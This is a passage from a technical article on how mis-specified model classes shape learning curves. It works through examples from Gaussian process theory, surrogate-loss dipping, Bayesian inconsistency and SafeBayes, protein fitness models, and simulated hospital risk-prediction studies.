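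The same can happen at every later stage, so for large d the curve can have any number of peaks. Sollich also ran simulations with d = 10 and various assumed noise levels, where the student's length scale was twice the teacher's. The curves had up to three peaks, and the theory matched them closely.

### Assuming too much smoothness or too little noise

With a single continuous input, the eigenfunctions are waves, and smoother covariance functions give less variance to the high frequencies. If the student's covariance function is too smooth, the student needs a lot of data to learn fine detail. When the teacher has covariance function exp(−|x − x′|/l), which produces jagged functions, the error of a matched student eventually falls as n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. If the student's covariance function produces differentiable functions instead, the error falls as n^(−1/4),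 and halving it takes 16 times as much.

With the radial basis function covariance, the error falls only logarithmically. An error proportional to 1/log n would need a million examples to fall to half its value at a thousand. Plotted over any realistic range of n, such a curve would look like a floor, although its limit is zero. Sollich's simulations agreed with these rates but covered too narrow a range of n to measure the exponents precisely. Wynne, Briol and Girolami (2021), in *Convergence Guarantees for Gaussian Process Means With Misspecified Likelihoods and Smoothness*, later studied when the predictions converge despite such wrong assumptions.

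This differs from the models with a fixed number of parameters in the previous section, whose estimation error eventually falls as 1/n whether or not the class is correct. A Gaussian process usually has infinitely many eigenfunctions, with eigenvalues that approach zero. At any sample size, the prior still outweighs the data for some of these eigenfunctions, so the effect of a poor prior never disappears entirely from the learning curve.

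A student that assumes too little noise fits the random errors in the training outcomes. Its learning curve has a plateau that lasts longer the smaller the assumed σ² is. If σ² is zero, the plateau never ends, because the student passes through every noisy point however many there are. This permanent floor involves no approximation error, since the class can come arbitrarily close to the teacher's function. The floor exists because the fitting method does not converge to that function.

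### Tuning the assumptions

In practice, analysts often replace their first guesses for the length scale and noise variance with the values that maximise the *evidence*, the probability that the Gaussian process assigns to the observed outcomes. Sollich (2004), in *Can Gaussian Process Regression Be Made Robust Against Model Mismatch?*, found that for high-dimensional inputs, a student with these values predicts as well as one that matches the teacher. Viering and Loog report that with these values, the peaks disappear and the error falls steadily in the problem with inputs of +1 and −1.

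The tuned values, including the noise variance, need not equal the teacher's. Sometimes no available setting reaches the theoretical maximum, and Sollich found that maximising the evidence can then make predictions worse.

### A wrong prior and a missing input

The difference between a small eigenvalue and a zero eigenvalue has a simpler counterpart in linear regression. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning*, Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy (2021) consider an outcome that is a linear combination of d independent inputs plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², with coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compare an ideal Bayesian forecaster with two forecasters whose priors are wrong, and measure the extra error as a Kullback-Leibler divergence.

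The first forecaster centres its prior on the wrong coefficients μ. Once the number of examples t is at least four times the number of coefficients d, its extra error is at most d‖μ‖² times the sum of 2/t² and a term that shrinks exponentially in t. With d = 100, σ² = 0.01 and ‖μ‖² = 1, this bound is about 0.0004 at 1,000 examples. The ordinary estimation error is about d/(2t), or 0.05, so the wrong prior mean adds less than 1 per cent to it.

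The second forecaster is certain that the last coefficient is zero, which amounts to leaving out that input. No amount of data can change this belief, because Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each value, and zero times anything is zero. Jeon and colleagues show that the extra error never goes below

½ E[ln(1 + X²/σ²)],

where X is the omitted input. With σ² = 0.01, this is about 1.8.

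A forecaster would reach that level by widening its forecasts by exactly the right amount for each value of X. One that keeps using a noise variance σ² of 0.01 does far worse, with a lasting error of 1/(2σ²), or 50, because log loss heavily penalises narrow forecasts that miss. Much of the harm from a missing input can therefore come from overconfidence, which wider forecasts would reduce even without the input.

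### Omitted inputs as label noise

Models with many inputs show how an omission affects the whole curve. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, let the outcome depend linearly on p + q inputs but fit only the first p. If all the inputs are independent and Gaussian, the combined contribution of the other q is a Gaussian variable unrelated to anything in the model. To the fitting method, it is the same as random error in the outcomes. If this contribution has variance m, the error of ordinary least squares above the pure noise σ² is approximately

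m + (m + σ²) × p/(n − p)

when n is larger than p and both are large. Like the curvature that the straight line missed in the parabola example, the omitted inputs both set a floor, here m, and add noise to the fit. With p = 50, m = 0.2 and σ² = 0.05, the error is 0.45 at 100 examples, 0.23 at 500 and 0.20 at 5,000. At 100 examples, more than half of it is estimation error, and four fifths of that estimation error comes from the omitted inputs. As n falls towards p, the second term grows without limit, so omitted inputs also make the overfitting peak higher.

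In this model, omitted inputs and pure chance produce the same distribution of the p inputs and outcomes, so nobody could tell from those data alone which of the two m comes from. As in the earlier example of an unrecorded variable, m counts as approximation error only if the dataset contains the omitted inputs.

Classification works similarly. *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) proves that omitted features act as additional noise in the labels, and that this noise shrinks as the classifier uses more features. In one of its examples, 800 features matter equally and the training set has only 400 points. Once the model had enough features to separate the two classes perfectly, adding more kept reducing the test error until all 800 were included. Adding irrelevant features after that raised the error again.

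*Kernel regression* gives the same kind of result for a wrong functional form. It makes the same predictions as Gaussian process regression, whose covariance function is here called a *kernel*. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) derives its learning curves with methods from statistical physics. Kernel regression learns a target from few examples if most of the target's variation lies in patterns with large eigenvalues. Any part of the target that the kernel cannot express acts like label noise, and either can make the learning curve rise by increasing the variance of the fit.

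For example, suppose a kernel gives the same value for x and −x, so that every fitted function is symmetric about zero. If the target is x² + 0.5x, with x uniform on [−1, 1], no such function can fit the term 0.5x, and the mean squared error has a floor of 1/12, or about 0.083. In a symmetric fit, 0.5x acts as scatter because it raises the outcomes on one side of zero and lowers them on the other. But x completely determines it, so a kernel without the symmetry could learn it from the same measurements.

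### What the solutions assume

Solved models are good evidence about mechanism because one can change a single assumption and calculate the effect on the whole curve. They show that a long plateau can end and that wrong smoothness assumptions can cause one. Like the general theorems, they require knowing the truth, so they cannot show how often either happens with real data.

The clean steps and exact formulas also depend on simplifications. Many of the results are exact only as the number of inputs goes to infinity, and they usually assume that the inputs are independent. If an omitted input is correlated with one in the model, the included input can partly stand in for it, so the omission no longer acts as pure noise. Sollich's curves are averages over many teacher functions, so the curve for a single function can look different. Even for a matched Gaussian process, eigenvalues alone cannot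 always predict the curve accurately, as Sollich and Halees (2002) showed with a solvable case in *Learning Curves for Gaussian Process Regression*.

The largest difference between these models and neural networks is probably that the models keep their patterns or features fixed during training, while a network can learn new ones. Montanari and colleagues consider their own model of omitted features too simple to explain why very large networks predict well.

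## Constructed problems in which more data makes predictions worse

The overfitting peaks in the solved models were temporary, but researchers have also constructed problems in which extra data make predictions worse permanently, or until very many more examples are added. Most of these problems work because the best member of a mis-specified class for one purpose can be poor for another, and more data bring the fit closer to whichever member does best in training. A correct class does not have this conflict, because it contains the truth, which is the best member for every purpose.

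### Dipping

People usually judge a classifier by its error rate, the share of cases it labels wrongly. Minimising the error rate often takes too much computation, so most methods minimise a surrogate loss instead. In 2012, Marco Loog and Robert Duin described problems in which the expected error rate of such classifiers falls as training examples are added, then rises and never returns to its minimum. They called this *dipping*. Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, trace dipping to two conditions that must both hold: the model class is mis-specified, and the classifier optimises something other than the measure used to judge it.

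Suppose we want to predict a label y, either +1 or −1, from one measurement x. In 80 per cent of cases x = y, in 19 per cent x = −y, and in the remaining 1 per cent x = −500y. Both labels are equally common in each group. We fit a line through the origin, wx, to the labels by least squares, and predict the sign of wx.

Only the sign of the slope w affects the labels. A positive slope mislabels 20 per cent of cases, and a negative slope 80 per cent. The noise floor is 19 per cent, which a rule can reach by predicting the sign of x for ordinary measurements and the opposite sign for extreme ones. No line can do both, so the class is mis-specified, but its approximation error is only 1 percentage point.

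Least squares gives a positive slope when the sum of x times y over the training examples is positive. Each ordinary example adds +1 or −1 to this sum, and each extreme one adds −500. A small training set usually contains no extreme examples, so the majority of its ordinary examples gives the slope the right sign. A larger set probably contains at least one extreme example, which outweighs all the ordinary ones and makes the slope negative.

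| Training examples | Error rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 2,480 |
| 7 | 26% | 1,100 |
| 100 | 58% | 360 |
| 500 | 80% | 7 |
| infinity | 80% | 0.99 |

The squared error falls throughout, so least squares is working as intended. The best line by squared error has a slope of about −0.002, because any sizeable positive slope produces huge errors at ±500. The classifier's error rate is lowest with seven training examples and exceeds 50% with unlimited data.

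Changing either the class or the loss would remove the problem. If the class allowed a separate prediction at each of the four values of x, least squares would estimate the average label at each value, and the signs of those averages are the best possible labels. If we kept the line but chose the slope with the fewest training errors, the error rate would fall towards 20 per cent.

Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, proved a stronger result with a similar set of four points. Their result covers every convex loss, which includes most surrogates in common use. For any such loss and any small share ν, they constructed a problem in which the best linear classifier mislabels only a share ν of the cases, while the one that minimises the surrogate mislabels nearly all of them. A few wrongly labelled points lie far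 from the boundary, and the rest lie very close to it. Misclassifying the close points adds little to the surrogate loss, so the few distant ones determine the classifier's direction.

The same paper shows when this cannot happen. Suppose the inputs are scaled to have length at most 1, and some linear classifier puts all but a share ν of the cases on the correct side of its boundary and at least 1/B away from it. The classifier that minimises the *hinge loss*, the surrogate used in support vector machines, then has an error rate below (B + 1)ν. If 1 per cent of cases fail this condition and the distance is a tenth, the error rate is below 11 per cent. No convex loss can improve on the hinge loss's worst case by more than a factor of two, and squared and exponential losses have much worse guarantees when B is large. The bound is useless in the earlier example because the ordinary points would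 lie 0.002 from the boundary after scaling.

Another approach is to avoid replacing a good model with a worse one. Loog and Viering describe a wrapper that works with any classifier. When more data arrive, it trains a new model, compares it with the old one on separate validation data, and switches only if the new one is significantly better. With high probability the error rate then never rises, although the classifier may learn more slowly. The wrapper would keep the seven-example line from the table, but it would not reduce the error below 20 per cent, because every candidate still comes from the same class.

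Loog and Viering also mention a case in which a decision tree's test error rose as the training set grew, although the model class itself may be adequate. The label depended on whether an odd or even number of yes-or-no features were "yes", a rule that a deep enough tree can represent. However, the algorithm chooses one question at a time, and no single feature carries any information about the label. A poor search method, like a poor model class, can apparently make predictions worse as training data is added.

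### Bayesian updating with the wrong noise

A Bayesian forecaster can predict poorly even when the best model in its class predicts the average outcome correctly. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows this with an ordinary linear regression. The outcome is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. The forecaster has 50 inputs and considers models that use none of them, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Every model assumes the noise has the same variance everywhere.

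In one version of the experiment, the assumption of constant noise is true, and the noise variance is 1/40. In the other, each point has a 50% chance of having random inputs and a noise variance of 1/20, and otherwise its inputs and outcome are all exactly zero. The average noise variance is still 1/40, and only the assumption of constant noise is wrong. The model with four inputs still contains the true average outcome, so the approximation error in squared loss is zero.

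Standard Bayesian averaging did very well when the noise assumption held. When the assumption was false, the posterior moved to larger and larger models as data came in. The squared error was about three times that of the best model in the class until around 100 examples, and then fell only slowly. Recovery took much longer with 100 available inputs than with 50, although the extra inputs made no visible difference when the assumption held. Loog and Viering describe the result as a broad peak in the learning curve.

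The points at zero lie exactly on the correct regression line, but including them can make predictions worse. In a related experiment, Grünwald and van Ommen fitted polynomials of degree up to 50 to 100 points, about half of them at zero, when the true function was flat. The fitted curve swung wildly, but standard Bayes predicted well when they trained it on the noisy points alone. Removing about 50 accurate observations therefore improved the predictions.

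Part of the cause is that only about n/2 of the n points in a sample are noisy, so a model with about n/2 coefficients can pass through all the noisy points. The points at zero already fit. A very small noise variance then raises the likelihood at all n points, although the model needed the extra coefficients to fit only half of them. If the noise were constant, the same gain would require about n coefficients. The prior penalizes such fits, but not strongly enough in this experiment.

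Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the problem to the difference between a single model and an average of models. A Bayesian forecast averages over the posterior, and an average of many normal distributions need not be normal. It can be narrow at zero and wide elsewhere, which no member of the class can be. The average therefore gets a very good log loss, sometimes better than the best member's, while its component models predict the mean outcome badly. For any single model with a given noise variance, a lower log loss implies a lower squared error, but this does not hold for averages. Someone who needs only a good log loss can keep using standard Bayes.

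This also explains how the example is consistent with the theorems on posterior concentration. With finitely many inputs, the posterior eventually concentrates on the best member of the model class, as expected from those theorems, but they don't guarantee that this happens quickly. With infinitely many inputs, Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it never happens, which their simulations suggest but do not prove.

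In 2007, Peter Grünwald and John Langford published a proof that in a more artificial classification problem, the posterior keeps most of its probability on bad models for ever, though not always on the same ones. The intuition comes from a simpler case, in which two models put a coin's chance of heads at 0.2 and 0.8, and the true chance is 0.6. The second model is closer to the truth, but after 50 tosses there is still about a 10 per cent probability that the data do not favour it. If the true chance of heads were 0.8, that probability would be about two in a million. Mis-specification thus makes it much more likely that a bad model will fit the data as well as a better one by luck. Grünwald and Langford's class contains infinitely many bad models, enough that at every sample size some of them fit this well by luck.

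### SafeBayes

Grünwald and van Ommen use the remedy already described for overconfident intervals, raising the likelihood to a power η below 1. Their method, *SafeBayes*, goes through the examples in order, measures how well individual models drawn from the current posterior predict each next outcome, and chooses the η with the lowest total loss. Because it scores the models one at a time, a posterior spread over very different bad models scores badly even if their average predicts well.

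In the coin-flip experiments, SafeBayes needed about twice as many examples to reach a given squared error as it did when the model was correct. This is about the best one could expect, since half the points contain almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes was usually only slightly worse than standard Bayes and sometimes better. Choosing the learning rate η by Bayesian methods or by cross-validation with log loss failed. Cross-validation with squared error worked well, which suggests that an analyst who cares only about squared error may not need the full SafeBayes procedure.

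The guarantee behind SafeBayes is weaker than these results. It assumes that no model in the class gives any outcome vastly more probability than another model does, which is false for ordinary regression with normal noise. It also applies to an average of all the posteriors computed so far, not to the latest one. Of the method's four versions, one did poorly and none of the other three was clearly best. Jewson lists several other ways to set the power, some of which aim for intervals with the right coverage rather than low prediction error. SafeBayes can only help the forecaster find the best model in the class, which happened to be excellent in this experiment.

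Grünwald and van Ommen call their setting "evilly chosen". The effect is smaller if the easy points are close to zero rather than exactly zero. It does not appear with one common prior unless the share of easy points is increased. They say further study is needed to find out whether anything similar happens with real data.

### Data from elsewhere

Additional examples can make predictions worse, even without unusual noise or outliers, if they come from a different part of the input range. In the parabola example, y = x², the best straight line on [0, 1] was x − 1/6, with an approximation error of 1/180. Suppose we want predictions on [0, 1], have plenty of data from there, and receive an equal number of examples from [−1, 0]. The pooled data cover [−1, 1], so the fit moves to the flat line y = 1/3. Its error on [0, 1] is 16/180, sixteen times as large as before. If only one example in ten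 comes from [−1, 0], the fit is roughly 0.18 + 0.38x, and the error on [0, 1] is still about seven times as large as the original.

The new examples are accurate and follow the same law as the old ones. If we were fitting quadratics, they would improve the estimates of all three coefficients. They make predictions worse here because a line can fit only one half of the parabola well at a time.

The extra examples can still improve predictions when data are scarce. Pooling adds 15/180, or 1/12, to the approximation error on [0, 1]. But if we start with n noisy examples and add n more, it also roughly halves the estimation error, from 2σ²/n to σ²/n, where σ² is the noise variance. Pooling therefore reduces the total error as long as n is below about 12σ², which is 48 examples when the noise variance is 4.

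Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* uses a line fitted to part of a parabola to distinguish this kind of error from overfitting. Overfitting comes from having too little data, whereas here the best line depends on which part of the parabola is sampled, so more data from the same part does not help. Loog and Viering classify *negative transfer* as a form of dipping, in which data from a related task make predictions on the target task worse. Training minimises the error on the mixture of both tasks, but the analyst cares only about the target task.

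The usual remedy is to weight each example by how common its input is in the target population relative to the training data. In the parabola problem, examples from the left half would get a weight of zero, which amounts to deleting them. Weighting requires knowing where the predictions will apply. It can also leave a small effective sample if inputs typical of the target population are rare in the training set.

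### Letting the model choose its data

In *active learning*, the learning method selects which examples to collect, usually those it predicts will be most informative. If its model class is mis-specified, it uses a wrong model both to choose the data and to fit them.

For fitting a straight line on [−1, 1] with constant noise, the two ends are the most informative inputs, because points far apart determine the slope best. If the truth were a line, taking half the examples at −1 and half at +1 would cut the estimation error by a third compared with random inputs. But if the truth is x², the outcome averages 1 at both ends, and collecting more data there brings the fit closer to the flat line at 1. That line's mean squared error over the whole interval is 8/15, six times the 4/45 that random inputs lead to.

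*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* splits the error of such a fit into three terms. The first is the approximation error, here 4/45. The second is the average squared distance between the fit and the best member, here (1 − 1/3)², or 4/9. This is usually estimation error, which fades with more data, but it persists when the training inputs are unrepresentative. The third is twice the average product of the best member's error and the fit's departure from the best member. These two amplify each other if they tend to have the same sign and partly cancel if they tend to have opposite signs. The third term is zero in this example, as it always is for least-squares lines when the best member is the best line for the test inputs, but it need not be zero for nonlinear models.

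The paper proposes a rule for selecting inputs that are informative, representative of the target population, and likely to make the errors cancel. In the paper's experiments, this rule predicted better than rules that used only the first criterion, only the second, or both of these. The third criterion is the hardest to meet because the best member's error depends on the unknown truth, so the rule has to use an approximation. The paper's bound on the error also grows with the largest ratio between the test and training densities, which is infinite for a design with all its points at the two ends.

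Loog and Viering note that learning curves in active learning often dip, with performance peaking before the full dataset is labelled. They suggest that active learning sometimes performs better only because its way of choosing data happens to suit the evaluation measure better than ordinary training does. If so, the advantage disappears once all the data is labelled.

### Targets that nobody observes

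Sometimes the quantity of interest is *latent*, meaning that it never appears in the data, so the analyst cannot measure the error that matters on new cases, as was possible in the earlier examples. An economist may want to know how much people value different drinks but sees only what they buy. Steinhardt supposes that people prefer cold drinks on warm days and that nobody recorded the temperature. A model fitted to purchases might attribute the effect to another variable that follows the weather, or overestimate how erratic the customers are. In either case, it could predict purchases well and still be wrong about what people want. Steinhardt is concerned about the same problem in AI systems that infer human values from behaviour, where the stakes are higher.

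Readers of the essay raised two objections. One was that the data are at fault, because they are too few or not rich enough to determine the latent variable. The other was that a capable learner would notice that a line fits a parabola badly and would try other curves. The second objection works for the parabola, because the misfit shows up in the observed outcomes, but it fails when a model can describe the observed data perfectly and still be wrong about the latent quantity.

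One such case comes from protein research, where biologists want to predict how a mutation affects a protein's *fitness*, roughly how well the protein works. They collect related sequences from many species, fit a probability distribution to them, and take high probability as a sign of high fitness, because evolution keeps what works. Weinstein, Amin and colleagues (2022), in *Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness*, point out that sequences can also be common because the species that carry them share a recent ancestor. They prove that no amount of sequence data can tell the two explanations apart without further assumptions.

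For example, suppose that two mutations have no effect on fitness, and that the second first arose in an organism that already had the first. Half of today's sequences have neither mutation, a quarter have only the first, and a quarter have both. No sequence has only the second. A fully flexible model with enough data will give that combination a probability of zero, and a biologist would conclude that it is fatal. A model that treats the two sites as independent is wrong about the data, because the mutations are correlated, but it gives the missing combination a probability of 0.5 × 0.25, or one eighth.

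All four combinations are equally fit, so the distribution that reflects fitness gives each a probability of one quarter. The Kullback-Leibler divergence to that target is 0.13 from the independent model and 0.35 from the true distribution of the data. If the flexible model had started from equal probabilities, it would have matched the target before training on any sequences, and more data would have moved it further from the target.

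Weinstein and colleagues prove that if a model class comes close enough to the fitness distribution, compared with how badly it fits the data distribution, then its best fit to the data is nearer to the fitness distribution than the data distribution itself is. The theorem covers many common classes, including all exponential families. Not every misspecified class helps, though. In one of their simulations, fitness depended on interactions between sites and ancestry had no distorting effect, and the independent-sites model was worse than a flexible one. In another, there were no such interactions and the sequences evolved along a family tree. The flexible model described those sequences better, but the independent-sites model estimated fitness better.

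Weinstein and colleagues also tested the idea on real proteins, using 37 laboratory assays of protein function and 97 human genes with known disease-causing variants. The true distribution of the sequences is unknown, so they used a very flexible Bayesian model to estimate it and how well it would predict fitness, allowing for the remaining uncertainty. The existing mis-specified models systematically predicted fitness better. This comparison is reliable only if the flexible model has seen enough data, because in simulations with few sequences the comparison favoured the mis-specified models too often. They therefore checked how the flexible model's performance changed as sequences were added.

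They conclude that bigger models and datasets will not be enough for this task. The argument depends on the laboratory measurements. Without them, nobody could tell a helpful simplification from a harmful one, because a better fit to the sequences would look like progress in either case.

### Curves that rise for other reasons

A rising learning curve does not prove that the model class is mis-specified. The best-known other cause is the overfitting peak seen in the solved models, also called *peaking* or *sample-wise double descent*. Such peaks can occur even with a correct class, although wrong assumptions made them worse in those models.

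More data can make a linear regression predict worse even when its approximation error is zero. In one example, the model includes all 50 independent inputs, the signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. When there are fewer examples than inputs, the regression uses the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly. The large-sample formulas of Hastie and colleagues put the error above the noise floor at 0.75 with 25 examples, 2.35 with 45 and 0.25 with 100, so going from 25 examples to 45 roughly triples this error. Loog and Viering trace the first observation of such a peak to 1989, decades before the name "double descent". A well-chosen penalty on large coefficients can remove the peak, at least when the inputs are independent and have equal variance.

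Even a simple, correct model can make worse predictions for a while as it gets more data. Loog and Viering give the example of a fair coin and a forecaster who begins with a uniform prior over the chance of heads. Before any toss, the forecast is one half, which happens to be exactly right, so the first toss can only move it away from the truth. After that toss, the forecast is one third or two thirds, and the expected log loss has risen by about 0.06.

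Loog, Viering and Mey showed that expected loss can also rise with more data when the training loss and the evaluation measure are the same. They proved that, for linear models without an intercept fitted by squared, absolute or hinge loss, and for any sample size n, there is a data distribution for which the expected loss is higher with n + 1 training examples than with n.

One constructed example has only two possible points. The outcome is always 1, and the input is 0.1 except in one case in 100,000, when it is 1. We fit a line through the origin by least squares. Without the rare point, the slope is 10, which fits the common point perfectly. If the rare point appears in a small training set, it lowers the slope and spoils the prediction for nearly every future case. Adding examples makes the rare point more likely to appear, but at first there are too few common points to outweigh it.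 The expected squared error therefore starts at about 0.00082, rises by 24 per cent to a peak near 100 examples, and then falls to about 0.00081.

This class is mis-specified, since no line through the origin passes through both points. The rise differs from dipping because the curve ends at the error of the best line in the class. Loog and colleagues also show that adding an intercept does not always prevent such rises, and that a small penalty on the slope can cause a rise where plain least squares has none. According to Loog and Viering's survey, it was an open question whether maximum likelihood always improves with more data when the class is correct.

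### From constructed problems to real ones

A single constructed problem is enough to disprove the claim, which many researchers believed, that expected performance always improves with more data, or at least does so once the sample is large enough. Loog and colleagues quote a textbook's version of this claim, that expected error must start falling once the sample size exceeds the VC dimension. The guarantees of agnostic learning remain true because they only bound the gap between the learned rule's error and that of the best rule in the class. The bound shrinks as n grows, but the gap can still widen for a time while staying below the bound.

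These constructed examples do not show how often more data makes predictions worse. Loog and Viering report that many practitioners dismiss them as artificial, and reply that nobody had shown the behaviour to be absent in practice. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a later database of learning curves, contains both peaks and dips on real datasets.

The constructions also differ in how unusual their data must be. The dipping example needs measurements 500 times the usual size, with labels that contradict the ordinary pattern, and the coin-flip regression needs a large share of points with almost no noise. The pooling example needs only a curved relationship, a straight-line model and two sources whose inputs are distributed differently, all of which are common. Shared ancestry affects every family of proteins. The last two mechanisms therefore seem more likely to matter in ordinary work, though the examples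 don't show how often either occurs.

The examples are more useful for choosing what to measure. In the table for the dipping example, squared error improves steadily while the error rate gets worse. A test set drawn from the pooled parabola data would give the flat line an error of 4/45 and would not reveal that a much better line exists for [0, 1]. An analyst could detect both problems by plotting the learning curve for the relevant measure on cases from the relevant population. For protein fitness, that requires laboratory experiments, because more sequences cannot reveal the error.

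## Experiments in which the truth is known: simulated patients and computed physics

Researchers can also study mis-specification under more ordinary conditions than in the constructed problems. They take realistic inputs, choose the rule that produces the outcomes, and measure how far a model's predictions are from that rule as the training set grows. They have done this for the risk of death in hospital, where chance plays a large part in each outcome, and for computer calculations in physics, which contain almost no noise.

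### How many patients a risk model needs

Medical researchers long planned studies by a rule of thumb of ten *events per variable*, where an event is a patient who has the outcome and a variable is a candidate input. With ten inputs and a death rate of 6.3 per cent, a study needs 100 deaths under this rule, or about 1,600 patients. Shamsutdinova and colleagues consider such rules too simple because they ignore how strongly the inputs predict the outcome, how correlated the inputs are, and whether the fitting method penalises large coefficients. Studies have recommended anything from 5 to 20 events per variable.

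In 2020, Richard Riley and others published a formula that starts from the accuracy the researchers want. It uses the *mean absolute prediction error*, the average difference between a patient's predicted risk and true risk, ignoring its sign. This measure leaves out the noise floor, so a perfect model scores zero even though it cannot foresee which patients will die. For a logistic regression with k coefficients, an overall risk φ and a target error E, the required number of patients is

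n = exp[(−0.508 + 0.259 ln φ + 0.504 ln k − ln E) / 0.544].

The constants are empirical. With this formula, n grows almost in proportion to the number of coefficients, and halving the target error takes about 3.6 times as many patients. *Development and validation of a machine-learning model* studied deaths among patients with sepsis and kidney injury. It applied the formula with 42 coefficients, an overall risk of 22 per cent and a target error of 5 percentage points, which gave an n of 1,507 patients.

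The formula gives a finite number of patients for every target above zero. This makes sense only if the model class contains the true relationship, because otherwise the error has a floor and no sample size can meet a target below it.

### Simulated deaths among real heart patients

Kalaycıoğlu, Pavlou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the sample size requirements of tree-based ensemble machine learning techniques*, tested what happens when the model is wrong. Their first dataset contains 217,216 British patients admitted to hospital with acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. There are ten inputs, and 6.28 per cent of the patients died in hospital. The experiment had four steps:

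1. Fit a model to the whole dataset and treat its predicted risks as the true risks.
2. Decide at random whether each patient dies, using that patient's true risk.
3. Draw a training sample of the size given by Riley's formula for some target, and fit several kinds of model to it.
4. Compare each model's predictions with the true risks of the patients outside the sample.

They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting. The patients' inputs stayed the same throughout, and only the data-generating mechanism changed. One mechanism was a logistic regression with *main effects* only, in which the log-odds of death are a weighted sum of the inputs. Another was *boosting*, which builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. A third, "neutral" mechanism matched none of the fitted models. It divided each continuous input into five groups and included every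 interaction between two inputs, giving 320 coefficients.

The table gives the median error in percentage points of risk. The first three result columns are for main-effects logistic regression, and the last is for boosting.

| Patients | Target error | Logistic model, logistic outcomes | Logistic model, boosting outcomes | Logistic model, neutral outcomes | Boosting model, neutral outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
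| 1,182 | 2.0 | 1.56 | 2.38 | 2.83 | 3.06 |
| 2,005 | 1.5 | 1.22 | 2.09 | 2.63 | 2.79 |
| 4,225 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.93 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 8,138 | 0.7 | 0.59 | 1.84 | 2.39 | 2.28 |
| 15,105 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 1.79 | 2.35 | 2.15 |

When the logistic model was correct, it beat every target. This agrees with *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2024), which found that the formula may overestimate the number of patients needed when the inputs predict strongly. When the logistic model was wrong, its error levelled off. Increasing the sample from 8,138 to 15,105 patients lowered the error by 31 per cent in the correct case, but by only 3 per cent with boosting outcomes and 2 per cent with neutral ones.

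If the estimation error is as large as in the correct case, and its square adds to that of the approximation error, as with independent errors, then subtracting the squared estimation error from the squared total error gives a rough height for these floors. The result is 1.7 to 1.8 points at every sample size for the boosting outcomes and 2.3 to 2.4 points for the neutral ones. It hardly changes while the sample grows almost thirteenfold, as should be the case for approximation error.

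By the same calculation, the logistic model needs about 3,000 patients to reach an error of 2 points on the boosting outcomes, 2.5 times the number the formula gives. It would never reach 1.5 points. The right multiple depends on how close the target error is to the floor, so researchers cannot correct for mis-specification by multiplying the formula's answer by a fixed factor.

Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues summarise the neutral results by saying that logistic regression and boosting both come close to the 2-point target with more than 12 times the recommended number of patients. Boosting might well reach the target with more patients, since its error was still falling at 15,105. The summary seems too optimistic about logistic regression, whose error was still 2.35 at that size and had fallen by only 0.04 over the last 7,000 patients added.

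A correct model would have been a poor choice for most of these sample sizes. By Riley's formula, a model with 320 coefficients needs about 29,000 patients to reach an error of 2 points, and about 22,000 to match the main-effects model's 2.35. The number needed to match it could be lower, since the formula overestimated the sample size needed when the model was correct, and a penalty on large coefficients would lower it further. With 2,000 patients, though, the misspecified model with 10 coefficients would probably still do better than the correct one with 320.

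### Why a real study could miss the floor

In a real hospital, nobody knows a patient's true risk, so researchers cannot calculate the errors in the table. They usually check *calibration* instead, by comparing predicted risks with how often patients die. One common measure is the *calibration slope*, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model, below 1 if the predictions are too extreme, and above 1 if they are too close to the average.

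By this measure, the wrong logistic models looked good. Their median calibration slopes were at least 0.9, their average predicted risk was very close to the actual death rate, and both improved with more patients. A main-effects model can be right on average about the patients it assigns a 10 per cent risk, while overestimating the risk for some and underestimating it for others.

The floor also has little effect on the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 for death and 0 for survival. A mean absolute error of 2.35 points adds at least 0.0235², or about 0.0006, to this score. The true addition may be a few times larger, since errors probably vary a lot between patients. Giving every patient the average risk of 6.28 per cent yields a Brier score of about 0.059. Most of the score is noise, so an error that averages more than a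 third of the typical patient's risk can look negligible.

### Adding curves to the model

The second dataset contains 54,081 patients admitted with heart failure, of whom 11.3 per cent died within 30 days. Nine of its 17 inputs are continuous, and some of these have curved relationships with the risk of death. Kalaycıoğlu and colleagues compared the main-effects model with one that uses *splines*, smooth curves made of joined polynomial pieces. The splines give each continuous input four coefficients instead of one, which raises the total from 17 to 44.

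| Patients | Main effects, spline outcomes | Splines, spline outcomes | Main effects, boosting outcomes | Splines, boosting outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,922 | 4.29 | 2.79 | 3.87 | 3.26 |
| 6,157 | 4.09 | 1.88 | 3.59 | 2.43 |
| 10,448 | 4.04 | 1.45 | 3.52 | 2.09 |

When outcomes were simulated with splines, 7,500 extra patients lowered the main-effects model's error by 6 per cent. Adding the splines to the model lowered it by 35 per cent with only the original 2,922 patients. The pattern is less extreme than in the parabola example because the effects of real inputs are only partly curved and estimating 27 more coefficients adds some error.

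The splines also helped when boosting had generated the outcomes, even though the spline model was then wrong too. Subtracting squares as before suggests a floor of about 1.5 points for the spline model and roughly 3.5 for the main-effects model. A richer model class can therefore help even if it does not contain the truth.

### Missing the target with a matching model

*Bagging* and *random forests* also combine many decision trees, but grow each tree separately on a random resample of the patients. The predicted risk is the share of trees that predict death. Random forests also restrict each split to a random subset of the inputs, which makes the trees differ more from one another.

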